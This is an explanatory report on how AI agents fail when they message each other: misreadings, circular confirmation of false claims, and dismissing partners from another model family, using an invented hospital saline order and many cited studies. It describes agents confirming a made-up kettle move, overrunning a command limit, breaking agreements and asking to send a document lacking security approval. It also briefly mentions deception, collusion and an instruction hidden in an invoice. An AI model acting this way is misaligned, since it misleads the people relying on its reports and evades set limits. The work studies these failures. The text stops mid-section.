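# Evaluating safety failures in communication between AI agents: misreadings, shared errors and unequal treatment

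## How AI agents communicate, and three ways it fails

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps and can use tools or send messages. By itself, a language model only continues text, adding a likely next piece (a token) at a time. Software around the model turns some of that output into actions, such as a web search or a purchase order, and returns the outcome as further text, which the model uses to write its next step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this cycle as a loop of planning, acting and observing, and does not count a system without the loop as an agent. By that definition, a program that finds an order number missing from an invoice, searches the mailbox for it and then pays or refuses is an agent, while a program that puts every invoice through the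 same two model calls is not. Verbs like "plan" and "read" are shorthand for patterns of output that, in a person, would go with planning or reading, without implying anything about whether the model understands.

An agent acts on behalf of a principal, the person or organisation whose authority it acts under. Its partners are the people and other agents it exchanges messages with. Someone who asks a personal assistant to book a train is both its principal and its partner. When the assistant writes to the railway's booking agent, the two agents are partners with different principals.

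### What a message carries

A model's context is all the text that it receives before it writes its next output. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* lists the usual contents: standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, outside data and the message history. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) points out that the request a user has just typed is only a small part of the context. The model has only this context and what it learnt in training to work from. The space is also limited, so on long tasks the software often replaces older material with a summary, which may shorten or omit a condition that the principal set earlier.

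When one agent communicates with another, its model usually writes a message, which the software adds to the receiver's prompt. The receiving model then processes the message along with the rest of the prompt (*Safety of Latent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026). *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a set of coordination puzzles for networks of agents, uses a simple version of this procedure. Each agent starts with a description of the task and the names of its neighbours. In each round, the software shows every agent the conversation so far, followed by its neighbours' latest messages, each under its sender's name, and the agent writes one message back to each neighbour. After a fixed number of rounds, each agent gives its final answer.

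A message between agents leaves out much of the context that made it clear to its sender. In August 2026 Anthropic released a feature that lets sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, message one another. According to Anthropic's guide, *Message your other Claude Code sessions*, the receiving agent gets the text, the sender's name and usually a reply address, but never the sender's conversation or files. In the guide's sample message, the sender reports that a database change has finished, names a new column and adds that a certain next step "is safe now". The receiver has to work out from its own context which database changed and what had made the step unsafe.

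Agents inside one team face a similar gap. A lead agent can give a new teammate opening instructions, but the teammate does not see the lead's earlier conversation. A helper agent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand to the lead. Agents at different companies see even less of each other. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, says A2A, a protocol for exchanges between agents, treats the other agent as opaque. Each agent sees the task's progress and a card that states what the other can do, but not the other's tools, memory, model or plan.

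Agents can also affect one another without sending messages. For example, one agent may save a file or change a calendar entry that another later loads into its context. Reid and colleagues count any such channel as a link between agents.

### Chain, star and mesh

Topology is the pattern of which agents can message which others. It is easiest to draw as a graph, with a dot for each agent and an arrow from each agent to every agent it can message.

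In a chain, each agent hands its work to the next. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) outline a chain for a manufacturer in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, in which one agent forecasts demand, a second orders raw materials to match, a third schedules the factory and a fourth books the lorries. *ST-EVO* (2026) classes MetaGPT and ChatDev, two well-known systems for writing software, as chains.

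In a star, all messages pass through a central agent. Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions* describes a small example in which three agents review the same code change, one for security, one for speed and one for test coverage. They report to a lead agent, which combines their findings. In a mesh, every agent is connected to every other. The same guide suggests a mesh for bugs with no obvious cause. In its example, five agents each take a different theory of why an app keeps closing and message one another directly to try to disprove the rival theories.

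A chain or a star of *n* agents has *n* − 1 links, while a mesh has *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Four agents therefore need three links in a chain or star and six in a mesh, and ten agents need nine and forty-five. The extra links let news cross a mesh in fewer rounds. News from one end of a ten-agent chain needs nine rounds to reach the other end, while in a star it needs at most two and in a mesh one. When a puzzle requires the whole network to agree, Grötschla and colleagues allow for this by setting the number of rounds at 2*D* + 1, where *D* is the greatest distance between any two agents. A chain of four in which neighbours can write both ways gets seven rounds, and a mesh of four gets three.

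These differences affect who can notice a mistake. In a one-way chain, the agent that books the lorries cannot send messages back to the agent that made the forecast. The outer agents of a star see only what the centre passes on, which is seldom the whole task. In a mesh, any agent can object to anything, but it may also hear the same wrong claim from several partners at once. Real systems mix these patterns, and some use a shared board where all agents post and read messages. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this shared message pool as a separate type, alongside layered, centralised and decentralised systems, which correspond roughly to the chain, the star and the mesh.

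### Why agents write to one another, and what can go wrong

The most common reason for agents to communicate is division of labour. A new employee needs a contract, a computer account and a place on the payroll. If a company gives each of these jobs to a separate agent, it will want the three to coordinate. Splitting a task also helps with limited context, because each agent can use its context for the details of one part.

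A second agent can also check the first agent's work. An agent reviewing its own program tends to repeat the assumptions it made while writing it, but a reviewer with a fresh context may not. This works only if the reviewer actually examines the program and the writer addresses the reviewer's comments.

Other exchanges happen because the agents have different principals. A buyer's agent has to write to a seller's agent because neither company will let the other handle its affairs. Reid and colleagues consulted firms about the market in mid-2026. They had not yet seen an organisation deliberately connect agents across several departments through explicit protocols, though in coding tools one agent already delegated work to others. But agents also meet without anyone planning it. Two employees' assistants may edit the same calendar, or a customer's agent may write to a help desk designed for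 human customers.

An agent that misunderstands a message may act on it, which can do more harm than a wrong answer to a quiz question. In a hypothetical case from the 2025 report by Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages a power grid tells a public-relations agent that a substation is "stable", meaning out of immediate danger but still fragile. The second agent announces that power is back to normal, thousands of households switch on their appliances, and the substation fails again. This can happen without any agent lying, and the grid agent can't restore the power by being more careful afterwards. Actions that involve more than one company are also hard to undo because one side can't reverse a contract or recall data by itself, and the remedies depend on people and courts, which are slow.

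Agents can also cause harm by disclosing information, even when what they say is accurate. An agent that works for several principals may include one principal's information in a message for another. A hospital agent explaining to a supplier why a delivery is urgent might name the patient.

Agents can also fail to act on warnings. Liu and colleagues describe a recorded run in which agents were building a tool for transferring files. A reviewer asked for support for interrupted transfers and for a check that would catch incomplete files. The testing agent instead added tests for an unrelated function that squares numbers, and they passed the next review. Each message followed plausibly from the one before, but no agent wrote the check. Such an omission is an annoyance in a file-transfer tool but could injure someone in software that calculates drug doses.

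### The hospital order

An invented example illustrates all three failures. A hospital's supply team uses four agents, which run on models from the same family and have the hospital as their principal. Agent A takes requests from the wards, agent B places and cancels orders, agent C plans deliveries and agent D keeps the stock records. A fifth, agent E, belongs to the wholesaler and runs on another company's model.

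Ward 3 has ordered forty bags of saline, but its cupboard is full until Friday. It asks A to have the wholesaler keep the bags in reserve, and E receives a copy of the request. A writes to B, "Hold the order for ward 3." In A's context, which includes the ward's request, this almost certainly means "keep it in reserve". B's context doesn't include the request but does include a morning's worth of cancellations, so B takes the message to mean "stop it".

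B cancels the order and notifies C and D. In the next round, C and D each write to the other that ward 3 no longer wants the saline. One round later, C records in its delivery plan that the ward withdrew its order, "confirmed by D", and D enters the same in its stock record, "confirmed by C", although neither agent has heard from the ward.

E now writes to the team: "Ward 3 asked to reserve this order, not to cancel it." C and D leave the order cancelled. They would have accepted the same message from an agent of their own model family and restored the order. On Friday the cupboard is empty and no saline arrives.

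B's error is a misinterpretation, which occurs when a receiver acts on a meaning different from the one the sender intended. A and B lacked common ground on this point, which is knowledge that both have and know they share. B's context supported its reading well enough, so an observer who saw only B's side of the exchange would find nothing odd. The observer has to know what A meant to establish the failure.

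The failure between C and D is that they reinforce each other's error. Each agent adopts the claim, meaning that it relies on the claim rather than just mentioning it, and then appears to confirm it to the other. The records seem to show two sources for the claim, but the messages trace back to a single cancellation notice from B, and the ward sent nothing.

C and D's disregard of E is unequal treatment, which means treating partners differently when no relevant difference between them justifies it. The proof comes from comparing how C and D respond to E with how they respond to identical words from an agent of their own family. The ignored message alone is not enough, since C and D might ignore every late correction. Some differences in treatment are justified. For example, the hospital's agents would be right to keep patient records from a wholesaler. But E's company and model are no reason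 to ignore a correction that one question to the ward could have settled.

Each of these failures can happen without the other two. Suppose B misreads "hold" and cancels the order, but C asks the ward before changing the delivery plan. The order is restored within minutes, and the misreading has not spread or depended on who was speaking. Or suppose A looks at the wrong line of a list and writes, in plain words, that ward 3 has cancelled. B, C and D understand A correctly but repeat the claim to one another until it looks well established. The agents have reinforced a false claim without misreading a message, and E was not involved.

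Unequal treatment can also occur alone. Suppose the order stays correctly in reserve, but the wholesaler recalls a faulty batch. E sends a recall notice to the hospital's agents, who understand it but file it without acting. If an agent of their own family had sent the same notice with the same evidence, they would have pulled the bags from the shelves at once. Patients may therefore receive faulty saline even though no false statement has circulated.

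Distinguishing these failures matters because fixing one may leave the others in place. If A had been required to choose between "reserve" and "cancel" on a form, B would not have misread the order, but the form would not have helped with the recall notice. Requiring C and D to name an original source would expose their circular confirmation, but E's message could still go unread.

### Deception, collusion and attack

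None of the agents in the hospital intends harm, and no outsider has interfered. That sets the three failures apart from some better-known dangers of systems with many agents. If A had chosen the word "hold" because it knew B would cancel, it would be deliberate deception. If C and D had secretly agreed to invent the ward's withdrawal to save money, it would be collusion, which *The AI risk repository* (2024), a catalogue of AI risks, defines as undesired cooperation between agents. If someone had hidden an instruction in a supplier's invoice telling any agent that read it to cancel the order and pass the instruction on, it would be an outside attack.

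*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) similarly treats miscoordination, conflict and collusion as separate failures, and the security of agent systems as a separate source of risk. B's misreading is a case of miscoordination, where agents with the same goal still fail to work together. In practice the categories overlap, because an attacker can exploit an ambiguous word or agents' readiness to confirm one another. If a log shows only the word "hold" and the cancellation, investigators may not be able to tell whether A made a careless mistake or meant to mislead B. The defences still differ, because a form with clear fields helps an honest sender avoid ambiguity but doesn't stop a dishonest one from entering false information.

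## What it means for one agent to misread another

To show that agent B misread agent A's "Hold the order for ward 3", an evaluator has to find out what A meant, what B took the message to mean, and whether the difference mattered. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, combines work from nine fields, from linguistics to communication engineering, and writes the test as

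*d*(*M*, *M′*) ≥ *τ*

Here *M* is the meaning the sender wanted to convey, *M′* is the meaning the receiver reconstructs, *d* is the distance between them and *τ* is the point at which the distance matters. Abbaschian sets *τ* by consequences, so a difference matters if it would lead the receiver to an action, commitment or conclusion that the sender did not want. An evaluator can see an agent's conclusions only in what it does or writes next.

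Nobody can inspect a sender's meaning directly, so Abbaschian asks for outside evidence, such as a later correction or the structure of the task. People who test agents have an advantage because they can write the sender's context so that the message can sensibly mean only one thing to the sender.

A misreading counts whether or not anyone notices it, even if the partners correct it a moment later. Otherwise, the count would leave out every error that a team caught.

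### Failures that look similar

Several other failures can end in the same cancelled order. The hospital's agents A and B could produce any of these:

| Failure | What happens | What would have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Misinterpretation | A means "reserve", B understands "cancel" and cancels | Clearer wording, or a question from B |
| Missing information | A never mentions the ward's request, and B cancels the order in a routine clear-out | Any message about the request |
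| False message, correctly understood | A looks at the wrong line and writes that the ward has cancelled, so B cancels | A check with the ward |
| Disagreement | B understands the request but refuses it because of a storage rule | A ruling from the hospital |
| Message understood but ignored | B restates the request correctly, then cancels anyway | A check on B's actions |

A lie belongs with the false messages. A receiver that believes it has understood the words as the liar hoped.

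Communication failures with different causes can be hard to tell apart in a log. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) describe a phone agent that did not tell its supervisor what format a username needed. The supervisor did not ask, and the logins kept failing. The researchers note that similar behaviour can arise when an agent ignores its partner's input, or when the software drops part of the conversation.

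A paired run can help find the cause. The evaluator runs the same task twice, changing only the factor under test, in this case the wording. If B cancels after "Hold the order" but not after "Keep the order in reserve", the wording caused the error. If B cancels both times, the evaluator should look for another cause, starting by checking whether B can restate the request.

### Hard cases for the definition

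Sometimes the sender has no definite meaning. In one of Abbaschian's invented examples, a manager asks a colleague to look into a client's account before Friday, and the colleague writes a risk analysis. The manager replies that this is not what was needed but cannot say what was, and settles on a short summary for a meeting only after two more exchanges. Abbaschian counts this as a misunderstanding that began with the sender. But the formula compares the sender's meaning with the receiver's, and the manager had no definite meaning when making the request. It seems fairer to record a fault in the request and not to penalise the receiver for choosing a reasonable reading. An evaluator can still ask whether the receiver should have requested more detail. The same problem arises if an agent writes "tidy up the data" and nothing in its context determines whether that means deleting duplicates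 or correcting dates.

Two readings may also lead to the same action. If the wholesaler is closed today, nothing leaves its warehouse whether "hold" means "reserve" or "cancel". B's misreading starts to matter only when the wholesaler reopens and B has to confirm or release the bags. Whether a misreading matters therefore depends on the task and the moment. A test can detect a misreading only if the rival readings call for different actions.

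Finally, the receiver may guess correctly. If B cannot tell which meaning A intended but happens to choose "reserve", the correct one, then by the definition B has not misinterpreted the message. Abbaschian separates uncertainty from error in the same way, since a receiver can be unsure but right, or confident but wrong. But a correct guess is weak evidence that B will interpret the next message correctly. If A means "cancel" half the time and B has no way to tell, B will be wrong in about half of all runs. Evaluators therefore need to repeat a test with different intended meanings before they conclude that an agent understands the message.

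### How partners build common ground

In 1991, Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan set out the standard account of how people avoid such errors. As Abbaschian summarises it, partners build common ground through a process called grounding. One partner puts something forward, and the other shows how they have taken it by accepting it, acknowledging it or asking for clarification. The partners need to understand each other only well enough for their current purpose.

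Replies differ in how clearly they show how a message was read. If A writes "Hold the order for ward 3" and B answers "OK, holding", B has accepted the message but repeated the ambiguous word, so A can't tell whether B will reserve the order or cancel it. Either "I'll keep the forty bags in reserve until Friday" or "I've cancelled the forty bags" would show A how B had read the message. If B asked "Do you mean reserve or cancel?", A could clarify before B acted.

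An "OK" or silence can hide a misunderstanding, because a listener may respond that way whether or not they understood the message as intended. Li, Gatt and Poesio (2025) studied this in *Grounded Misunderstandings in Asymmetric Dialogue*, using 128 recorded conversations in which one person guides another along a route. The two people have slightly different maps and cannot see each other's. In one example, the guide's map shows two parked vans and the follower's shows one. The guide says to go to the parked van and the follower agrees, but they mean different vans until the guide objects.

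Li and colleagues used GPT-5 to label what each speaker meant by some 13,000 such expressions. Full misunderstandings were rare, but they arose systematically where one map showed a landmark twice and the other showed it once. The same words made sense on both maps, so neither speaker had a reason to ask.

People usually catch misunderstandings because they check for them constantly. Abbaschian cites a survey of twelve languages in which someone stopped to repair a misunderstanding about once every 1.4 minutes. In a separate experiment, people did this less often when they knew an artificial agent had produced the words. An agent may have no chance to do it if its software requires an action in reply to every message.

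### Ambiguous words and overestimated common ground

Abbaschian's taxonomy has eleven mechanisms. Eight mainly create a divergence, two mainly make an existing one worse, and the last, a failure of repair, determines whether anyone finds and corrects the divergence. Ambiguous wording is the simplest mechanism. A word may have several senses, a pronoun may fit two nouns, or "soon" may mean an hour to one partner and a week to the other. In fog at Tenerife on 27 March 1977, an airline captain radioed that the aircraft was "at takeoff", meaning that it was already rolling. The controller thought it was waiting at the takeoff position. The aircraft hit another on the runway, and 583 people died.

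Abbaschian models the receiver's choice of reading with Bayes' rule. The probability of a meaning, given the message, is proportional to how likely that meaning was beforehand multiplied by how likely a sender with that meaning would be to use those words. Suppose senders write "hold" in half of their requests for a reserve and in a tenth of their requests to cancel. After a morning of cancellations, B's context makes "cancel" nine times as likely as "reserve" before the message arrives. Multiplying gives 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for "cancel" and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 for "reserve", so the probability that "hold" means "cancel" is 0.09/0.14, or 64%. If A's context, which includes the ward's request, instead makes "reserve" nine times as likely as "cancel", the probability that "hold" means "reserve" is 98%.

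An agent should not always act on the most likely reading of a message. If wrongly cancelling does ten times as much harm as wrongly reserving, the expected harm is 0.36 × 10 = 3.6 for cancelling and 0.64 × 1 = 0.64 for reserving. B should therefore keep the bags or ask, even though "cancel" is the more likely reading.

A sender may choose vague words because it overestimates how much context the receiver shares. In an example that Abbaschian bases on documented failures, a clinician handing over a patient to a colleague mentions "some abdominal discomfort". The clinician suspects internal bleeding but assumes that the colleague knows the wider picture. The colleague takes the phrase to mean ordinary pain after surgery.

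Li, Gatt and Poesio (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Sharing*, found a similar bias in models that judged the map conversations. They asked each model whether the two speakers currently meant the same landmark. From the transcript alone, Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model, caught 67.7% of the mismatches. When it also had both maps, it caught only 51.8%, although its overall accuracy rose from 61.4% to 73.7%. A written description of the maps had a similar effect, while blank images made the model much more likely to report a mismatch. The model apparently took a landmark's presence on the maps as evidence that the speakers had agreed on it. The strength of the bias varied across the other four models. All five models judged conversations between people, so the result does not show how often agents make this mistake in their own conversations.

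A receiver can also know what its partner sees and fail to use that knowledge. In a psychology experiment that Abbaschian retells, a director asked for the tape. The participant reached for a roll of adhesive tape that the director could not see, although both could see a cassette tape.

### Qualifiers lost in summaries

A summary can change a message's meaning without adding anything false. "The pump is probably the cause, but we haven't tested it" may become "The pump is the cause" or "Cause: pump". The reader cannot tell whether the original sender was certain or a summarising agent removed the doubt.

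Abbaschian gives an invented example with higher stakes. A head of state asks an AI assistant to write to the defence ministry without saying whether the ministry should prepare for an action or carry it out. The assistant chooses the more consequential reading. The ministry's assistant treats the letter as an order and summarises it without any hedging, and the minister takes the lack of hedging as a sign of urgency. No one gets a chance to check what the head of state meant. The example shows how the error could occur but gives no evidence of its frequency. Relay experiments, which pass a text through a row of agents, can measure such losses of meaning.

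### Invented details in a simulated household

An agent that lacks a detail can ask for it, look it up or make it up. A language model can easily make it up because it will produce a likely continuation whether or not its context contains the fact. If someone tells an agent to book "the usual room" and it has no record of earlier bookings, it may choose a room and carry on as if that were the one. In that case, the receiver has misread the message. If the sender invents a detail instead, the receiver may understand the message correctly even though it is false.

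In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue*, Dongre and Hakkani-Tür (2026) mostly studied cases where the sender invented information. They placed a four-legged robot and a humanoid in a simulated house. A separate copy of a language model planned for each robot. The robots started in different rooms and could not see each other's records of the house. Only the humanoid could clean, fill or switch on objects, so the two had to cooperate.

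The experiment compared silent pairs of agents with pairs that could send messages. It counted a conflict when both agents chose the same action on the same object at the same time. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, silent pairs had conflicts in 94.1% of joint decisions and completed 70.6% of tasks. When agents could send messages, but each message replaced an action, conflicts fell to 1.5% and task success fell to 52.9%. When messages did not replace actions, the conflict rate was 22.4% and task success was only 41.2%, so lost turns cannot explain the whole decline in success. Success also fell with the two other models when messages replaced actions, by 37 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Haiku and by 5 with Mistral Large.

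One task, in the version with free messages, began with moving an electric kettle to the entryway, but the simulation never contained an electric kettle. The robot immediately reported that it had moved the kettle. The humanoid first wrote that it could not find the kettle, then confirmed that the step was complete. When the robot admitted that it did not know where the kettle was, the humanoid replied that the step was already done. Much later, the humanoid reported putting the kettle on a dining-room chair. The pair completed none of the task, while a silent pair had completed 83% of it. The humanoid understood the robot's first report, so this was a false message that both agents came to rely on, not a misreading.

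In about two thirds of the references the software counted, neither agent had seen the object. Dongre and Hakkani-Tür attribute the lower success rate to these references, but the two-thirds figure overstates the evidence, since it includes references to objects that an agent expected to find because the instruction mentioned them. Their measure of shared beliefs also adds such an object to the receiver's beliefs but not to the sender's, so mentioning it automatically lowers the measured agreement.

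The success rates also don't match the 80 episodes the paper says they are based on, because no whole number of successes out of 80 comes to 70.6%. The reported rates fit 51 episodes. Success fell with all three models, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

### One message, two situations

A true, clearly worded message can still fit two situations that require different actions. Heng (2026) states in *Global Coherence* that an agent can always choose a valid action if and only if all the situations that would give it the same context share at least one valid action. When they share none, no amount of reasoning can guarantee a valid choice.

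Random guessing also has an exact limit. Suppose *k* situations look identical to the agent and no action is valid in more than one of them. Its chances of success in each situation add up to at most 1, so its chance in the worst situation is at most 1/*k*. With three situations, it can guarantee at most a one-in-three chance of success. It may do better on average by assuming the most common situation, as B did after a morning of cancellations, but it will then fail in the rarer ones.

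Heng tested this with 40 tasks in which teams made, undid and restored changes to a shared setting. The log left out the last event, so three different histories looked the same. A language model solved all 40 tasks when it could see that event. Without it, longer reasoning, reviewer roles and majority votes produced between 12 and 17 correct answers, close to the 13 expected from guessing. When Heng added one sentence stating the missing event, the model again solved all 40.

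Agents that talk only among themselves therefore cannot recover a fact that none of them has seen. In the hospital team, A has seen the ward's request, so B would need to ask only one question to recover the missing fact.

Agents can also fail together when they have all the information they need. In another of Heng's tests, a team of three agents was allowed to run 20 commands in total. There was a good reason for each command, but no agent was responsible for the limit, and the team exceeded it in all five runs. When the agents could see the running total, they still exceeded the limit in four out of five runs. The failures stopped only when the software refused the twenty-first command. Five runs per version is a small sample, but the last result is bound to hold because the software makes it impossible to exceed the limit.

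Agents may agree in pairs and still hold inconsistent information as a group. Suppose three agents record the length of a beam in metres, millimetres and inches. If one conversion divides by 25 instead of 25.4, its result looks plausible. The error shows up only when someone converts the length through all three units and back, and one metre becomes 1.016 metres. Clearer wording would not prevent this or the overspending. Someone has to check all the conversions together, or, in the case of overspending, be responsible for the spending limit.

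### A negotiation in which talking helped

Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, tested whether two agents could make a plan together and keep to it. The agents shared a supply of resources, such as wood and stone, and each had private projects that needed different amounts. Each agent could send up to five messages before both placed their orders at the same time. If the combined orders exceeded the supply, both received nothing. Each game had four such rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash played 720 games in every possible pairing. Yao and colleagues used only scenarios that each model could solve alone with full information, so the difficulty of the puzzles alone could not explain a pair's failures.

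Pairs of agents earned much more joint reward when they could communicate. When their goals conflicted most, they earned 63.2% of the best possible joint reward with communication and 18.0% without it. When their goals were fully compatible, they earned 87.2% with communication and 56.8% without it. According to the abstract, pairs "consistently fail" to reach the best outcome, but in 81.7% of games they reached it in at least one round.

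Some of the remaining failures followed an apparent agreement. The agents asked for too much in 15.7% of rounds, and a judge model (a language model that scores other models' outputs) found a broken agreement in 41.7% of those. Some agents proposed a split and then worked out a new one as if they had never made the offer. Others went back to an order that earned them more. Yao and colleagues suggest that the models failed to connect the agreed quantities to their own later actions. In other cases, pairs repeated a poor split or divided everything equally even though their projects had different needs. Pairs also tended to do worse when one agent lost its memory of earlier rounds, though not with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

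To separate misunderstanding from these other problems, Yao and colleagues ran 120 games in which GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash could see each other's projects from the start. The share of rounds in which the judge found the agents mistaken about each other's position fell from 37.5% to 1.0%. Broken agreements barely changed, from 14.8% to 13.8%, and the share of rounds with the best joint outcome went from 52.9% to 50.0%. The judge's labels agreed only moderately with human labels on a sample of 40 rounds, but the drop in misreadings is large. Since the best joint outcome did not become more common, misreading a partner was only part of the problem in this game.

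Talking may have helped the negotiators and hurt the household agents because the negotiators discussed their own projects and budgets, which were in their contexts, while the household agents often discussed objects that neither had seen.

### How many failures come from misreading

Cemri and colleagues provide the best-known count of what goes wrong in teams of agents. They collected 1,642 records of runs from seven open-source systems that worked on programming, mathematics and general tasks. From a close reading of about 150 of these, they derived fourteen types of failure in three groups. Flaws in system design account for 44.2% of the failures they recorded and poor checking of results for 23.5%. The remaining 32.35% fall into a group they call inter-agent misalignment:

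| Failure between agents | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| Acting against one's own stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| Drifting away from the task | 7.4% |
| Not asking for clarification | 6.8% |
| Restarting the conversation without cause | 2.2% |
| Ignoring another agent's input | 1.9% |
| Withholding information | 0.85% |

Cemri and colleagues link this group to agents that fail to model what other agents need to know. *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark built on their work, likewise defines the group by agents' failure to track or interpret one another's roles, knowledge and intentions. That description does not suit the largest item in the group, because an agent that reasons correctly and then does something else may have understood its partners.

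Not asking for clarification is the failure type closest to misinterpretation, but its 6.8% share is not an estimate of how often agents misread one another. An agent may guess correctly without asking. It may also misread an instruction and be counted as disobeying the task, a type that accounts for a further 11.8%. A judge model assigned most of the labels. It agreed well with human experts, but it had only the records to work from, and these contain little evidence of misreadings that went unnoticed.

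The models are also old. The newest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from February 2025, nearly two years ago, and the others include GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-4o (May 2024). *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) examined 3,211 failed debates between more recent and older open-weight models. It mainly found uncorrected errors and premature consensus (agreement before anyone has checked the evidence), so it gives no newer figure for misreading.

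## How to test whether agents understand each other

A test of understanding needs comparison runs that rule out other explanations for a success or failure. If an order is cancelled, the hospital's agent B may have misread agent A's message, but it may instead have lacked a fact or called the wrong tool. Agents can also succeed without understanding each other. In a tabletop puzzle from *Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (2025), two agents hold different clues, yet some versions of the agents had high success rates without communicating. These versions made more moves that broke the rules, which the final score did not reveal.

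### Separating misreading from other causes

For two agents to solve a task together, the message format has to carry enough information, the sender has to select the relevant facts, and the receiver has to use them correctly. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) tests these conditions separately. Its main control is a full-information run, in which one agent receives everything the team knows and does the task alone. If that agent fails, the task may be too hard for the model. If it succeeds where the team fails, the cause lies in the exchange between the agents.

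A message audit helps to find the cause of a failure, because an outcome score doesn't distinguish between types of error. The evaluator lists the facts the task requires and checks which of them reached the receiver. *AgentAsk* (2025) reports a message-by-message audit of 824 logs, in which annotators agreed closely (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The audit produced four error types, which the survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists as data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap.

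The auditor has to judge a message from the receiver's position, because a message that is clear to someone who has read the whole log may be unintelligible to its recipient. *Measuring and Reducing Unusable Replies of LLM Agents* (Jiang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) automated this check for reports that agents send to people. A "reader" model is given only what the person has seen. It lists the questions the person would need answered and must quote a passage that answers each one. Of 480 replies from eight current models, 54% failed this test, often because they used labels that the agent had coined while working. The reader model agreed with the majority of five human annotators on 82% of a separate set of replies. To audit messages between agents, an evaluator could give the reader model the receiving agent's context instead.

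An audit of messages can miss the ones an agent should have sent but didn't. *Communication Boundary Failures in Multi-Agent Language Models* treats the decision whether to act, wait or write to a partner as a separate source of failure.

In a third control, the evaluator asks the receiver to restate the message before acting. The restatement has to name a concrete action, not just repeat the ambiguous word. This request may prompt the agent to reconsider, so the evaluator should also run the task without the request.

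An agent that restates a message correctly may still act wrongly. In an example from *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent receives a message that calls a document's security approval a formality. The agent acknowledges that the approval is missing, then asks to send the document anyway.

### Reporting tasks with a known information limit

Chu and Shen built tasks for which they could calculate the best possible result. In the simplest, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely. If the agents tell each other the type they know, they can tell whether the order is right. If each sends only its estimate of the probability of a match, both correctly write 50%, and neither learns whether the order is right.

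The information lost by a message format is

Δ = *R*(reports) − *R*(all evidence)

Here *R* is the lowest average error that any reader could achieve. Chu and Shen measure error as the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true answer. A reader who can only say 50% has an error of ln 2, or about 0.69, while a reader with the evidence has an error of 0. The format therefore adds about 0.69 to the error, however well the receiver reads.

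In a larger version with several product specifications, combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while forwarding the specifications gave 60. On another task, the measured loss for Qwen3.5-27B, a mid-sized open model, was within 0.020 of the calculated Δ in all nine settings, so the model's own reading errors added very little to the loss.

Another task tested whether agents choose the right facts to send. One agent had an error code, the other had a manual of 16 or 64 yes-or-no entries, and they could exchange only 64 tokens of messages. The team answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the agent with the manual sent entries without having seen the code, and all 100 when the other agent sent the code first.

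Chu and Shen also found that a model can receive a complete message and still make errors in using it. They compressed a manual of 1,024 entries so that all of it reached the receiver, Qwen3.5-27B, which answered 22 of 25 cases correctly. With eight times as much room for reasoning, it answered all 25 correctly. The audit had already ruled out a missing fact, so the three errors must have come from how the model used the message.

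Gemma-4-E4B, a smaller model, left out the code in 32 of 50 exchanges, but its team still answered 35 cases correctly. A guess on a yes-or-no entry is right about half the time, so most of these omissions did not show in the final score.

These tasks separate missing information from poor use of information more clearly than any other design here. They provide little evidence about ambiguous wording, because software copied the selected facts into numbered fields.

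### Puzzles in which each agent sees only part

Agents solving puzzles through free conversation can give vague descriptions and make wrong assumptions. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) ran 400 conversations between pairs of GPT-4o agents on four such puzzles, and the pairs solved 60.5% overall. They solved 34% of the games in which one agent described four abstract symbols to a partner that had to pick them out without seeing the target. Success was 55% when one agent guided the other across a map, 73% when they filled in a grid together and 80% when they looked for differences between two pictures.

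GPT-4o then served as the judge model and listed 1,621 errors, which software grouped by similarity:

| Error | Share of errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading an image | 5.6% | Reporting the wrong symbols on the grid |
| Poor spatial reasoning | 6.0% | Directing a partner into a visible obstacle |
| Losing track of progress | 15.1% | Repeating a blocked move |
| Not using feedback | 21.2% | Resubmitting a rejected answer |
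| Poor checking | 34.7% | Declaring the grids identical when a tool reports a difference |
| Unclear communication | 17.4% | Describing objects only as "some items near the towel" |

Hernandez and Wilson group the first two rows as perception failures (11.6%), the next two as adaptation (36.3%) and the last two as coordination (52.1%). Coordination can fail without any misunderstanding, because two agents can understand each other perfectly and both wrongly believe that the grids match. The 52.1% therefore doesn't show that misunderstanding caused half the failures. Even the 17.4% covers vague or repetitive messages whether or not the receiver misread them.

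The shares also count errors in games that the agents won. Poor checking appeared in 89.3% of successful conversations and 70.3% of failed ones. Failure to use feedback distinguished successes from failures much better, appearing in 21.5% of successes and 78.5% of failures.

Adding six instructions to both agents' prompts raised success to 70.5% in 200 further games. Only one of the six asked for precise wording and confirmation of shared understanding, so the gain can't be attributed to better understanding alone. Hernandez and Wilson report no full-information run, so a failed symbol game could result from a poor description, a misread description or a model that cannot tell the symbols apart.

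Hernandez and Wilson report that *AsymPuzl* (2025), another puzzle in which two agents each see only part of the information, includes a run with one fully informed agent. The agents could have solved the communication problem by sending everything they saw, but most did not do so by default.

### Teams with private states

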